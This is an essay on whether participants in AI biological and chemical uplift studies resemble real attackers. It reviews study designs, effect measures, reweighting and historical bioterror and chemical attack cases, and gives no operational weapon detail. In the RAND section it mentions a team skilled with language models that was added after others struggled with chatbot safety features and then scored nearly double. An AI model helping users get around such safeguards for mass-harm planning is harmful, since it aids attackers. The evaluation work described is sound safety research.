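# Do participants in AI biological and chemical uplift studies resemble real attackers?

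## What an uplift study measures and whom it is meant to represent

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. The design comes from medicine, where some patients get a new drug and others do not, and researchers have also used it to study programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. In biosecurity, the task is part of the work that a biological or chemical weapon would require, or a harmless stand-in for it. The worry is that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might give useful scientific help to somebody who wants to cause mass harm.

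Companies act on the results of uplift studies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to thresholds of dangerous capability, and an uplift study is one way to find out whether a model has reached one. Testing the model directly is quicker, but such tests don't show what a person can do with the model's knowledge, and the two can differ widely. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has pointed out that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. Yet in an eight-week trial with 153 novices, access to the AI models of mid-2025 did not significantly raise the share who completed all the core laboratory tasks.

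Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance). Researchers who want to model malicious actors cannot recruit them, so they recruit students, professionals or domain experts instead, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. How much these differences matter depends on what the experiment estimates.

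### Two arms, a task and a score

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, illustrates the parts of the design. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never done hands-on laboratory work and randomly split them into two groups, or arms, of five. The control arm had the internet without AI tools, while the AI arm had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Both arms had three days to put a gene into laboratory bacteria and make the bacteria produce a harmless protein. Each attempt was scored pass or fail using an instrument that could detect the protein. On the first attempt, one person in the control arm succeeded (20%), compared with three in the AI arm (60%).

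Chance could easily have produced that gap. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a random split would still put three or more of those four in the AI arm about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues call their study a pilot and say it was too small for a statistically significant result.

Uplift studies have a control arm because nobody can attempt a task for the first time both with a model and without one. Researchers therefore compare groups, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to the model. Without a control arm, the result is very hard to interpret. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise by Soice and colleagues (2023) in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information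 on how to start a pandemic. The chatbots gave them a good deal, but no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. Policy writers call this addition the marginal risk.

Uplift is measured relative to a control arm, and researchers choose what that arm may use. Most biosecurity studies allow basic internet access, but it is becoming harder to keep that access free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. If the models help at all, either kind of AI use gives the control arm some of the benefit, and the study underestimates uplift.

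The word "uplift" itself is less settled than its use in company documents suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts four usages. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, apply the word to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and Anthropic uses it with a similar focus but no definition of the method. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. An Amazon team has one of the more exact definitions: Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, count as uplift the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or execute mass-casualty misuse that is due to the model,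 compared with public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

Here, uplift means how much access to an AI model improves people's performance, compared with people who have other resources such as the internet. It can be zero or negative, since a model can waste people's time or mislead them.

### The same result as a difference and as a ratio

Researchers can express uplift in two main ways. The difference is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the control arm, in percentage points. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second. (The "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.) Some papers report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes per failure in the two arms and exceeds the risk ratio whenever the AI arm does better. Three invented studies show how far these measures can part:

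| Study | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| B | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Studies A and B show equal uplift and C shows the most when uplift is measured as the difference in success rates, but A shows by far the most when it is measured as a risk ratio. A journalist could truthfully write that the model in study A doubled people's chances of success, or that it helped one person in twenty.

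The choice of scale affects how people judge the evidence. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, cite experiments in which doctors' readiness to prescribe a treatment changed with the scale used to report its effect. The difference is a more direct measure of the harm a model might do, since a hundred attempts would yield five additional successes in each of A and B. The ratio shows a change more clearly where success used to be rare, but it is undefined if nobody in the control arm succeeds and cannot exceed 2 if half the arm succeeds. Hard tasks are better for detecting uplift on any scale, and Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish.

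The choice of scale matters even more when a result is applied to other people. Colnet and colleagues use the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its former level in patients at both moderate and mild risk. The difference was 8 percentage points in the first group (from 20% to 12%) and 0.6 of a point in the second (from 1.5% to 0.9%). Suppose that study A's participants were novices, and that the same model is given to trained people who succeed 30% of the time without it. If the difference carries over, they would succeed 35% of the time. If the ratio carries over, they would succeed 60% of the time. We cannot tell from the data on novices which is right.

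### From the participants to the attackers

Random assignment supports a claim about the people who took part, under the conditions in which they worked (internal validity). External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks and conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the target population (the people the study is meant to inform us about) separately from the sample, and it provides a template sentence for stating results with the appropriate scope. Stated that way, the Los Alamos result would be roughly that, among ten employees without laboratory experience, access to o1 raised first-attempt success at a three-day bacterial task from 20% with the internet alone to 60%. Applying this result to terrorists requires the further assumption that the model would help them about as much as it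 helped the employees.

Statisticians have a way to relax that assumption when the sample and the target contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. They estimate the effect for each kind separately and then average the effects, using the proportions of the target:

Effect in the target population = the sum, over all subgroups, of (the subgroup's share in the target) × (the effect in the subgroup)

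Suppose that a model adds 2 percentage points to the success rate of novices and 12 points to that of trained people. A study whose sample is 80% novices will measure an average uplift of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points. If 80% of the attackers who matter are trained, the average uplift among those attackers is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 points. Even with no error in the experiment, the study's average is less than half the number a policymaker needs.

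Researchers can also apply this correction to individual participants. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2022) weights each participant by their subgroup's share of the target divided by its share of the trial. In its example, the people who respond best to a treatment make up 75% of the trial but only 30% of the target, so the unweighted trial overstates the effect. Weights of 0.4 for these people and 2.8 for everyone else correct this. In the example with novices, each novice would get a weight of 0.25 and each trained participant a weight of 4. The estimate would be less precise, because with 100 participants, 20 people would account for four fifths of the weight, ten in each arm if the split were even.

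Averaging the subgroup effects by their shares gives the overall effect when uplift is measured as a difference, but not when it is measured as a ratio. Suppose that novices go from 1% to 3% and trained people from 20% to 32%, which gives the same effects of 2 and 12 points. In the sample of mostly novices, the overall rates are then 4.8% and 8.8%, a ratio of 1.8. In the target of mostly trained people, they are 16.2% and 26.2%, a ratio of 1.6. (Averaging the two subgroup ratios, 3.0 and 1.6, by their shares in the sample would give 2.7, which is not the sample's overall ratio.) The uplift is therefore more than twice as large in the target as in the sample when measured in points (10 versus 4), but slightly smaller when measured as a ratio. Whether a study of novices understates the danger can depend on which measure its readers use.

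*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) sets out the conditions the formula requires. Every relevant kind of person in the target must be present in the sample, because a subgroup with no participants has no measured effect to put into the sum. For example, Gupta and colleagues admitted to the biology part of their study only people who had completed at least one college course in a field such as microbiology and had not finished a degree in the life sciences. That suits their question, which concerns non-experts, but no weighting of such a sample can yield the effect for somebody with a doctorate in the life sciences. Researchers must also have measured every trait that changes the effect and differs between sample and target. Finally, taking part in the study must not itself change how much the model helps.

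The formula also needs each group's share of the target population, which is much harder to estimate for attackers than for patients. A medical researcher can sample patients from hospital records, but nobody has a representative sample of future attackers, and past attackers are few and varied. The shares must therefore come from a threat model, a stated account of who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have and which steps they must complete. In the example, the result ranges from 2 points if every attacker is a novice to 12 if every attacker is trained.

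Study participants differ from plausible attackers in five ways that could change the size of the uplift. They work for hours, days or a few weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for months or years. They are motivated by pay or interest rather than by wanting the result itself. Study rules, which an attacker would ignore, keep them away from dangerous materials and often restrict the tools and people they may consult. Many have little scientific training, while an attacker may have a degree or a colleague with one. Some have barely used a chatbot, while an attacker has time to learn to use one well.

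Reweighting can deal with only some of this. Participants vary in training and skill with AI models, so a large enough study can estimate the effect at each level. But the time limit and the rules are the same for everyone. If no participant had six months, there is no six-month subgroup to give more weight, so an estimate for six months has to rest on some other kind of argument. Degtiar and Rose point out that most such methods correct for differences between people but assume that the setting, the treatment and the way outcomes are measured stay the same.

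Attackers have more time and drive than volunteers, but the studies don't necessarily understate uplift, because time and drive would help the control arm too. For example, in a short study, 5% of participants might succeed without the model and 10% with it. With six more months, the AI arm might reach 30% while the control arm, stuck on problems that no web page explains, reaches 10%. Uplift would then grow from 5 points to 20. Or the control arm might solve the same problems more slowly and reach 28%, which would shrink uplift to 2 points even though attackers as a whole had become far more dangerous. The short study would have measured 5 points in both cases.

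## The people who took part in the main studies

In 2024, three organisations published uplift studies in which people planned attacks on paper. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a RAND exercise with teams of researchers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024; LLM stands for large language model) covers 100 people who worked alone. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) briefly describes an exercise with pairs of people.

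Later studies used difficult exam-style questions or took place in real laboratories. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices at a computer for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a joint project of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The laboratory studies are the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues and the eight-week trial with 153 novices mentioned earlier. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

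| Study | Participants | Background | Time available | AI model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | 45, in 15 teams of three | Researchers; most teams mixed strategy, biology and AI experience | 7 weeks, up to 80 hours each | Two chatbots of summer 2023 | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI | 100 individuals | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | One session of up to 5 hours | GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant |
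| Meta | Teams of two | No formal training, or some | 6 hours | Llama 3 | No significant uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 individuals | 10 mostly from outside the sciences, 47 with technical degrees or studies | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Several models of early to mid-2025 | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 individuals | Employees without laboratory experience | About 3 days per attempt | OpenAI's o1 | 1 of 5 succeeded without AI and 3 of 5 with it, on the first attempt |
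| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | 153 individuals | 81% undergraduates, at most two weeks of laboratory work | 8 weeks, 39 sessions of 4 hours | Models of mid-2025 from three companies | 6.6% finished the core tasks without AI and 5.2% with it |

Most of these people were novices in some sense, but each study defined "novice" differently. Los Alamos took only people who had never worked in a wet laboratory (one where people handle biological samples or chemicals). Active Site allowed up to two weeks of such work. Zhang and colleagues relied on what people reported about their own backgrounds, and OpenAI's students needed at least one university course in biology. The studies therefore measured effects on somewhat different groups.

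### Planning an attack on paper

RAND's 45 participants were researchers who played the part of malicious actors. Twelve of the 15 teams, or "red cells", had a recommended mix of skills, with a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with language model experience. Some members knew little about past biological weapons plans. RAND accepted this because it wanted to know whether a chatbot could supply that knowledge.

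The red cells worked on four scenarios. Each specified the attackers' aims, the location, the people they wanted to harm and the resources they had. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. For every scenario, one red cell had only the internet, while two others each had the internet and one of two chatbots. Each cell had to write an operational plan.

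Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). Each plan received one score for biology and another for operations. Mouton and colleagues combined the two with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for operations and 1 for biology would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operations fail.

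The teams with chatbots did not write significantly better plans, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. The study was too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. The 36 people in the red cells produced only 12 plans, four without a chatbot and eight with one. In a standard two-sided test that treats each plan as one observation, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much the teams' scores vary) to be significantly different. Few interventions have effects that large. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot, and they recommended using more teams and more similar ones in future studies.

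The other three teams show how much the choice of participants could matter. RAND gave all three the same scenario and a chatbot. The two crimson cells had relevant operational experience but little experience of biology or language models. The black cell was highly experienced with language models but had no experience of biology or operations. According to Walsh (2024), RAND added the black cell partway through the study, after noticing that some red cells were struggling with the chatbots' safety features. The black cell's average score was almost double that of the corresponding red cells.

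That is a striking result for a team without a biologist, but it comes from three people. RAND also had no black cell that used only the internet, so we can't tell how much of the high score came from the chatbot rather than the people, and can't estimate uplift for this kind of participant.

OpenAI recruited 100 individuals instead of teams. Half were biologists with a PhD and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students. OpenAI accepted only "US persons", a legal category made up mainly of citizens and permanent residents, and ran criminal background checks. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

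Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from initial idea to release. Every participant answered all five in writing. An expert in threat assessment graded the answers without knowing which ones came from participants who had GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades. The accuracy score, from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained the key steps. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it.

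With GPT-4, the experts scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and the students 0.25 points higher. Their scores for completeness, which measured whether an answer had the necessary detail, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI also counted how many people reached 8 out of 10 on a task, a level it treated as a reason for concern. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 reached it, but these differences weren't significant either.

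It isn't clear from these numbers whether GPT-4 helped trained people more than untrained ones, because the two groups used different versions of the model. Only the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Their larger gain could be due to their training, the model or chance. The students were also less typical than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25 and more education and experience than expected. OpenAI therefore warned against drawing strong conclusions from their results or comparing them with the experts.

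OpenAI said its conclusion differed from RAND's, and suggested that the unrestricted model, the larger sample and the shorter individual tasks might explain why. But neither study found a statistically significant effect. RAND took this to mean that the models of the time offered no meaningful help with planning, while OpenAI took a consistent but uncertain gain to mean that GPT-4 might help experts find information. OpenAI's reading seems more reasonable to me as a general approach, because a small study that finds no significant effect has not shown that there is none.

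Meta's exercise is the only one of the six studies here to include chemical attacks. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. In some teams neither member had formal training, and in others both had some scientific or operational experience. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or for the chemical and biological scenarios separately. Its account is much less detailed than RAND's or OpenAI's, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the exercise could have missed.

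### Answering difficult questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups. The ten people in what they call the non-STEM group (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, but one was studying for a degree in computer science and another had studied computer networking. The other 47 people had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer coding and design tasks, and most did only one. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them.

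The ten-person group worked both with and without AI, alternating from one question to the next. This is a sensible design for a small group because the comparison doesn't depend on whether the stronger people happened to land in one arm. However, people may learn something from a model on one question and use it later on a question where they have no model, which would make uplift look smaller than it is. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 47 STEM participants to a single condition.

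The questions came from eight benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), most of which cover practical biology such as virology or laboratory troubleshooting. People in the AI condition could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the control condition, people could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries. After adjusting for differences among people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

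They also state that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, and they label the interval that way in their results section. At 5% accuracy, a person gets 5 answers right for every 95 wrong, so the odds are 0.053. At 17%, the odds are 17 to 83, or 0.205. The ratio of the two is 3.9, and rounding in the percentages can explain the difference from 4.16.

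The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4 (17 divided by 5). Rounding doesn't explain the difference between 3.4 and 4.16, because even true accuracies of 4.5% and just under 18% would give a ratio of only 4.0. Taken literally, "4.16 times more accurate" would mean an accuracy of about 21%.

The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ only modestly here because both accuracies are low. They would differ much more for people who do well without AI. If an odds ratio of 4.16 also held for trained people who answer half the questions correctly on their own, their accuracy would rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high. Applying this result to a more skilled attacker therefore requires knowing whether 4.16 is an odds ratio or a ratio of accuracies.

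Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on two of the three other benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts did better on the third, general molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25%.

I would be cautious about the claim that AI helped novices outperform experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar multiple-choice sets. Some of the novices' advantage may come from the extra time. The comparison between novices with and without AI doesn't have this problem, because both groups had the same time limit.

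The models didn't help on one long virology task, where participants averaged 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper describing the method behind the task. They suggest that this removed much of what a model could have added, because participants no longer had to search for the right paper and only had to interpret it. If they are right, the measured uplift depends on how much good material the control participants already have, and an attacker who has already found the key papers would gain less from AI than the main result implies.

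The result also rests on only ten people, because the same ten worked through all six sets of written questions, which contained 206 tasks. Having many questions makes the estimate for these ten more precise, but it provides little information about how much uplift would vary among other novices.

### Working in a laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues gave their ten Los Alamos participants two attempts at the bacterial task. On the first attempt, one participant without AI succeeded, compared with three with AI. Most of this gap arose on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right stage and trigger production of the protein. One of the four remaining participants without AI managed this, compared with three of five in the AI arm.

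The results after both attempts are less clear. The paper reports that three out of five people succeeded without AI and four out of five with it, but its account of the individual attempts includes only two successes in the control arm, one on each attempt. Whichever figure is right, the second attempt is a poor measure of uplift, because laboratory experts gave brief guidance to people who got stuck in either arm, which may have substituted for help from the model.

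The Active Site trial was 15 times as large. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities in the Boston area, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. Applicants had to be adults, understand English well enough to follow technical instructions, and be free for the whole eight weeks. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, could not complete the safety training, or refused to follow the study's rules.

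The participants selected under these criteria were young, with an average age of about 24, and 81% were undergraduates. Half were studying or had studied a biological science, and about a third another STEM subject. Hong and colleagues state that the remaining 18% came from the humanities or other fields, but their table of participants' backgrounds lists only about 6% as non-STEM. None had a doctorate. Although the participants were new to laboratory work, many had more scientific education than a typical member of the public.

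Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus AI. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the control arm, software blocked AI tools on the study's devices. Four control participants later reported using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

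Participants worked on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless substitute materials. They learned to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that does not cause disease, and measure an amount of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to work out which materials to request. But the laboratory was already fully equipped, so they did not have to set one up. Staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

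Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by the share of people who completed the three middle tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Five of 76 people did so without AI (6.6%) and four of 77 with it (5.2%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI multiplying it by 2.6.

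There were weaker signs of a benefit elsewhere. In the cell task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of the AI arm reached the step. They then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.6). I think these results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but the combined analysis was planned only after they had seen the data, and its range includes no effect.

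### Why the Active Site trial could have missed a real effect

The trial was large compared with earlier uplift studies, but so few people succeeded that it had little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The subject specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions were far too high for novices working for eight weeks, with or without AI.

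Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed in the control arm, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Such an effect would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people in an arm to nine or ten. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the success rate to about 17%.

The original plan assumed a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, an odds ratio of 2.9, which is nearly the same effect size. The drop in power from 90% to 73% therefore comes almost entirely from the low success rate in the control arm. This complicates the advice to choose tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because if most of the AI arm fails too, a trial needs many more people to detect uplift.

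The Active Site trial is more informative about very large effects. Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models from the same period and found that accuracy on written questions more than tripled. An equally large effect on completing the core laboratory tasks would lie outside the trial's confidence interval, which ends at a 2.62-fold increase. The participants and tasks differed, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that gains in answering questions overstate gains in lab work.

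None of these studies measured how much AI helps trained people in a laboratory, so they provide no figure for this group that could go into a reweighted estimate. Both laboratory studies excluded trained people. The trained participants in the six studies (OpenAI's experts, the biologists in RAND's teams and some of Meta's pairs) all did written tasks, with models that are now more than two years old. Anthropic has since tested newer models with biologists who hold doctorates, but it also asked them for written protocols.

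## Who has carried out or attempted biological and chemical attacks

The lack of laboratory results for trained people would matter little if attackers were usually novices. The best check on this is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of twentieth-century cases by a researcher at the US National Defense University. Carus searched open sources for every instance in which somebody used, acquired or threatened to use a biological agent, meaning a disease-causing organism or a poison that an organism produces. The 2001 revision covers cases through the end of 2000.

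Of the 269 allegations he researched, 20 concerned governments acting in secret. He could confirm 180 of the other 249:

| What they did | Terrorists | Criminals | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired an agent and used it or tried to | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent without using it | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed interest only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
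| All confirmed cases | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

Carus classifies people as terrorists if they act for a political, religious or other ideological cause, and as criminals if they act for money, revenge or another private motive. Three quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, most of them about anthrax. Someone obtained an agent in only 33 of the confirmed cases. Most of the 180 cases therefore involved people who never began the work that uplift studies try to measure.

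Among the cases where Carus could establish how many people took part, 43 involved a single perpetrator, 19 a group of two to four, and three a larger group. Loners carried out 12 of the 21 cases in which an agent was used. Carus classed none of the loners as terrorists, but he knew how many people took part in only eight of the 27 terrorist cases. In the small groups, usually one person had the scientific skill and the others directed or helped.

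Carus could judge the perpetrators' training in 59 cases. In 23 of these, at least one perpetrator had a scientific or medical background, and 16 of the 23 involved a physician or a microbiologist with a doctorate. In the other 36, no perpetrator had any known training. The untrained perpetrators obtained an agent five or six times (he gives both figures), and only one of them, a prison inmate who killed a guard, used it.

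That contrast probably overstates what training does, because many of the 36 were bluffing. Eight were extortion plots, and among all the extortion cases only one blackmailer actually had an agent. He had a doctorate in microbiology. People who never tried to make an agent provide no evidence of how hard it would be for someone without training. Carus had too little information to judge the remaining 121 cases, but 91 of those were anthrax threats, which he thought probably came from people without technical expertise.

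The reweighting formula needs the share of trained people among the attackers in the threat model. That share is 39% among the 59 cases, and could be as high as 95% among the 21 cases of use, since only one of those involved somebody known to lack training. With the invented effects used earlier (2 points of uplift for novices and 12 for trained people), the average uplift would be 5.9 points at the lower share and 11.5 at the higher one. The same study could therefore give an estimate about twice as large if the threat model included only people who had used an agent, rather than everybody who had threatened or planned to.

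### People who caused harm

Only one of the five terrorist groups that used or tried to use an agent is known to have made anybody ill. In September 1984, followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh who lived in a commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles with salmonella. According to Carus, about 751 people fell ill and 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The group's leaders wanted to keep townspeople from voting in a county election so that their own candidates could win. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse in the commune, set up the operation and relied on a trained laboratory technician for the bacteriology, and neither job requires a doctorate.

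Some of the criminals had much more training. Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese physician and bacteriologist with long laboratory experience, infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before police arrested him in 1966. He was angry about his treatment as a junior doctor, and he may also have wanted patients for his typhoid research. In two older murder cases, from 1910 and 1933, a man who wanted a relative dead lacked such skills and recruited a physician who had them. Both men would count as novices in a threat model based only on the instigator's education.

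The 2001 anthrax letters fall outside Carus's survey. Somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court examined the evidence. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. We know very little about the attacker unless the FBI was right, in which case he had decades of relevant experience and access to a specialised laboratory through his work.

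The deadliest attack on this list took place on 20 March 1995, when members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries. The cult had also used sarin in the city of Matsumoto the year before.

Aum had far more resources than any other group described here. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided the cult should bring it about. The change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. Its members included an organic chemist, a cardiologist and several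 physicists. It built a chemical weapons plant with equipment it bought openly.

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks and killings themselves. Other members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for. The inner circle had already helped conceal one death and then committed several murders. Bleek thinks each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone to leave.

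### People who tried and failed

Aum's biological programme ran alongside the chemical one and, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one. Most of what we know about its inner workings comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which drew on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the results.

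The programme began in 1990, when the cult tried to produce botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Its leaders abandoned the work that autumn because they expected a police raid. They started again in 1992 with anthrax and returned to the toxin in 1993. The man in charge had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. Another senior member was a physician.

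The cult's work was crude. Its first product had no effect on mice, but members released large quantities of it around Tokyo anyway. Some members accidentally exposed themselves and stayed healthy. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, and that even with one, it would probably have failed at several later steps.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. Years of effort and a great deal of money did not make up for what the programme lacked, so a determined attacker will not necessarily complete the tasks that volunteers in uplift studies leave unfinished.

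R.I.S.E., a small group in Chicago in the early 1970s, had an even more extreme aim than Aum. Its two young leaders wanted to kill most of humanity so that the species could start again. Carus reports that the group had acquired several agents and was close to releasing them when police arrested the leaders. The arrests stopped the attack, but we can learn little from this case about how difficult the science is, because we don't know whether the release would have hurt anybody.

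The 2001 invasion of Afghanistan interrupted al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme. The group's leaders had spoken openly in the late 1990s about wanting such weapons, and American forces found documents and facilities that revealed the beginnings of an anthrax programme. According to the 9/11 Commission, the people who worked on it included Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from a university in California. He spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. Of the people described here, he is perhaps the closest in education to the students in uplift studies.

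Lone offenders have often chosen ricin, a plant poison. Three of the untrained people in Carus's survey made some, though none of them used it. Thomas Lavy, a survivalist in Arkansas, killed himself after his arrest in 1995, and investigators never learned what he had wanted the ricin for. Pascale Ferrier posted ricin to President Trump and to officials in Texas in 2020. It harmed nobody, and a US judge sentenced her in 2023 to almost 22 years in prison. In July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, then 17, murdered three girls with a knife in the English town of Southport. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 to the murders and to producing ricin.

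Cases like these make it hard to say what counts as success. Rudakubana would count as a success in a study that scored only whether somebody could produce the substance, even though the substance he made killed nobody.

### Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University in Virginia, has the best-known explanation of why biological weapons programmes achieve so little. She interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked on the former American and Soviet programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) and a 2014 book with the same main title, she argues that information and materials are not enough, and that a programme's ability to develop and use expertise matters more.

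Much of that expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and find hard to write down. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives the example of a young Belgian scientist who went to a New York laboratory to learn one step in making poliovirus. Students learn the technique from textbooks, but it took him about a year to do it reliably. When he went home he couldn't repeat it, perhaps because the water was different.

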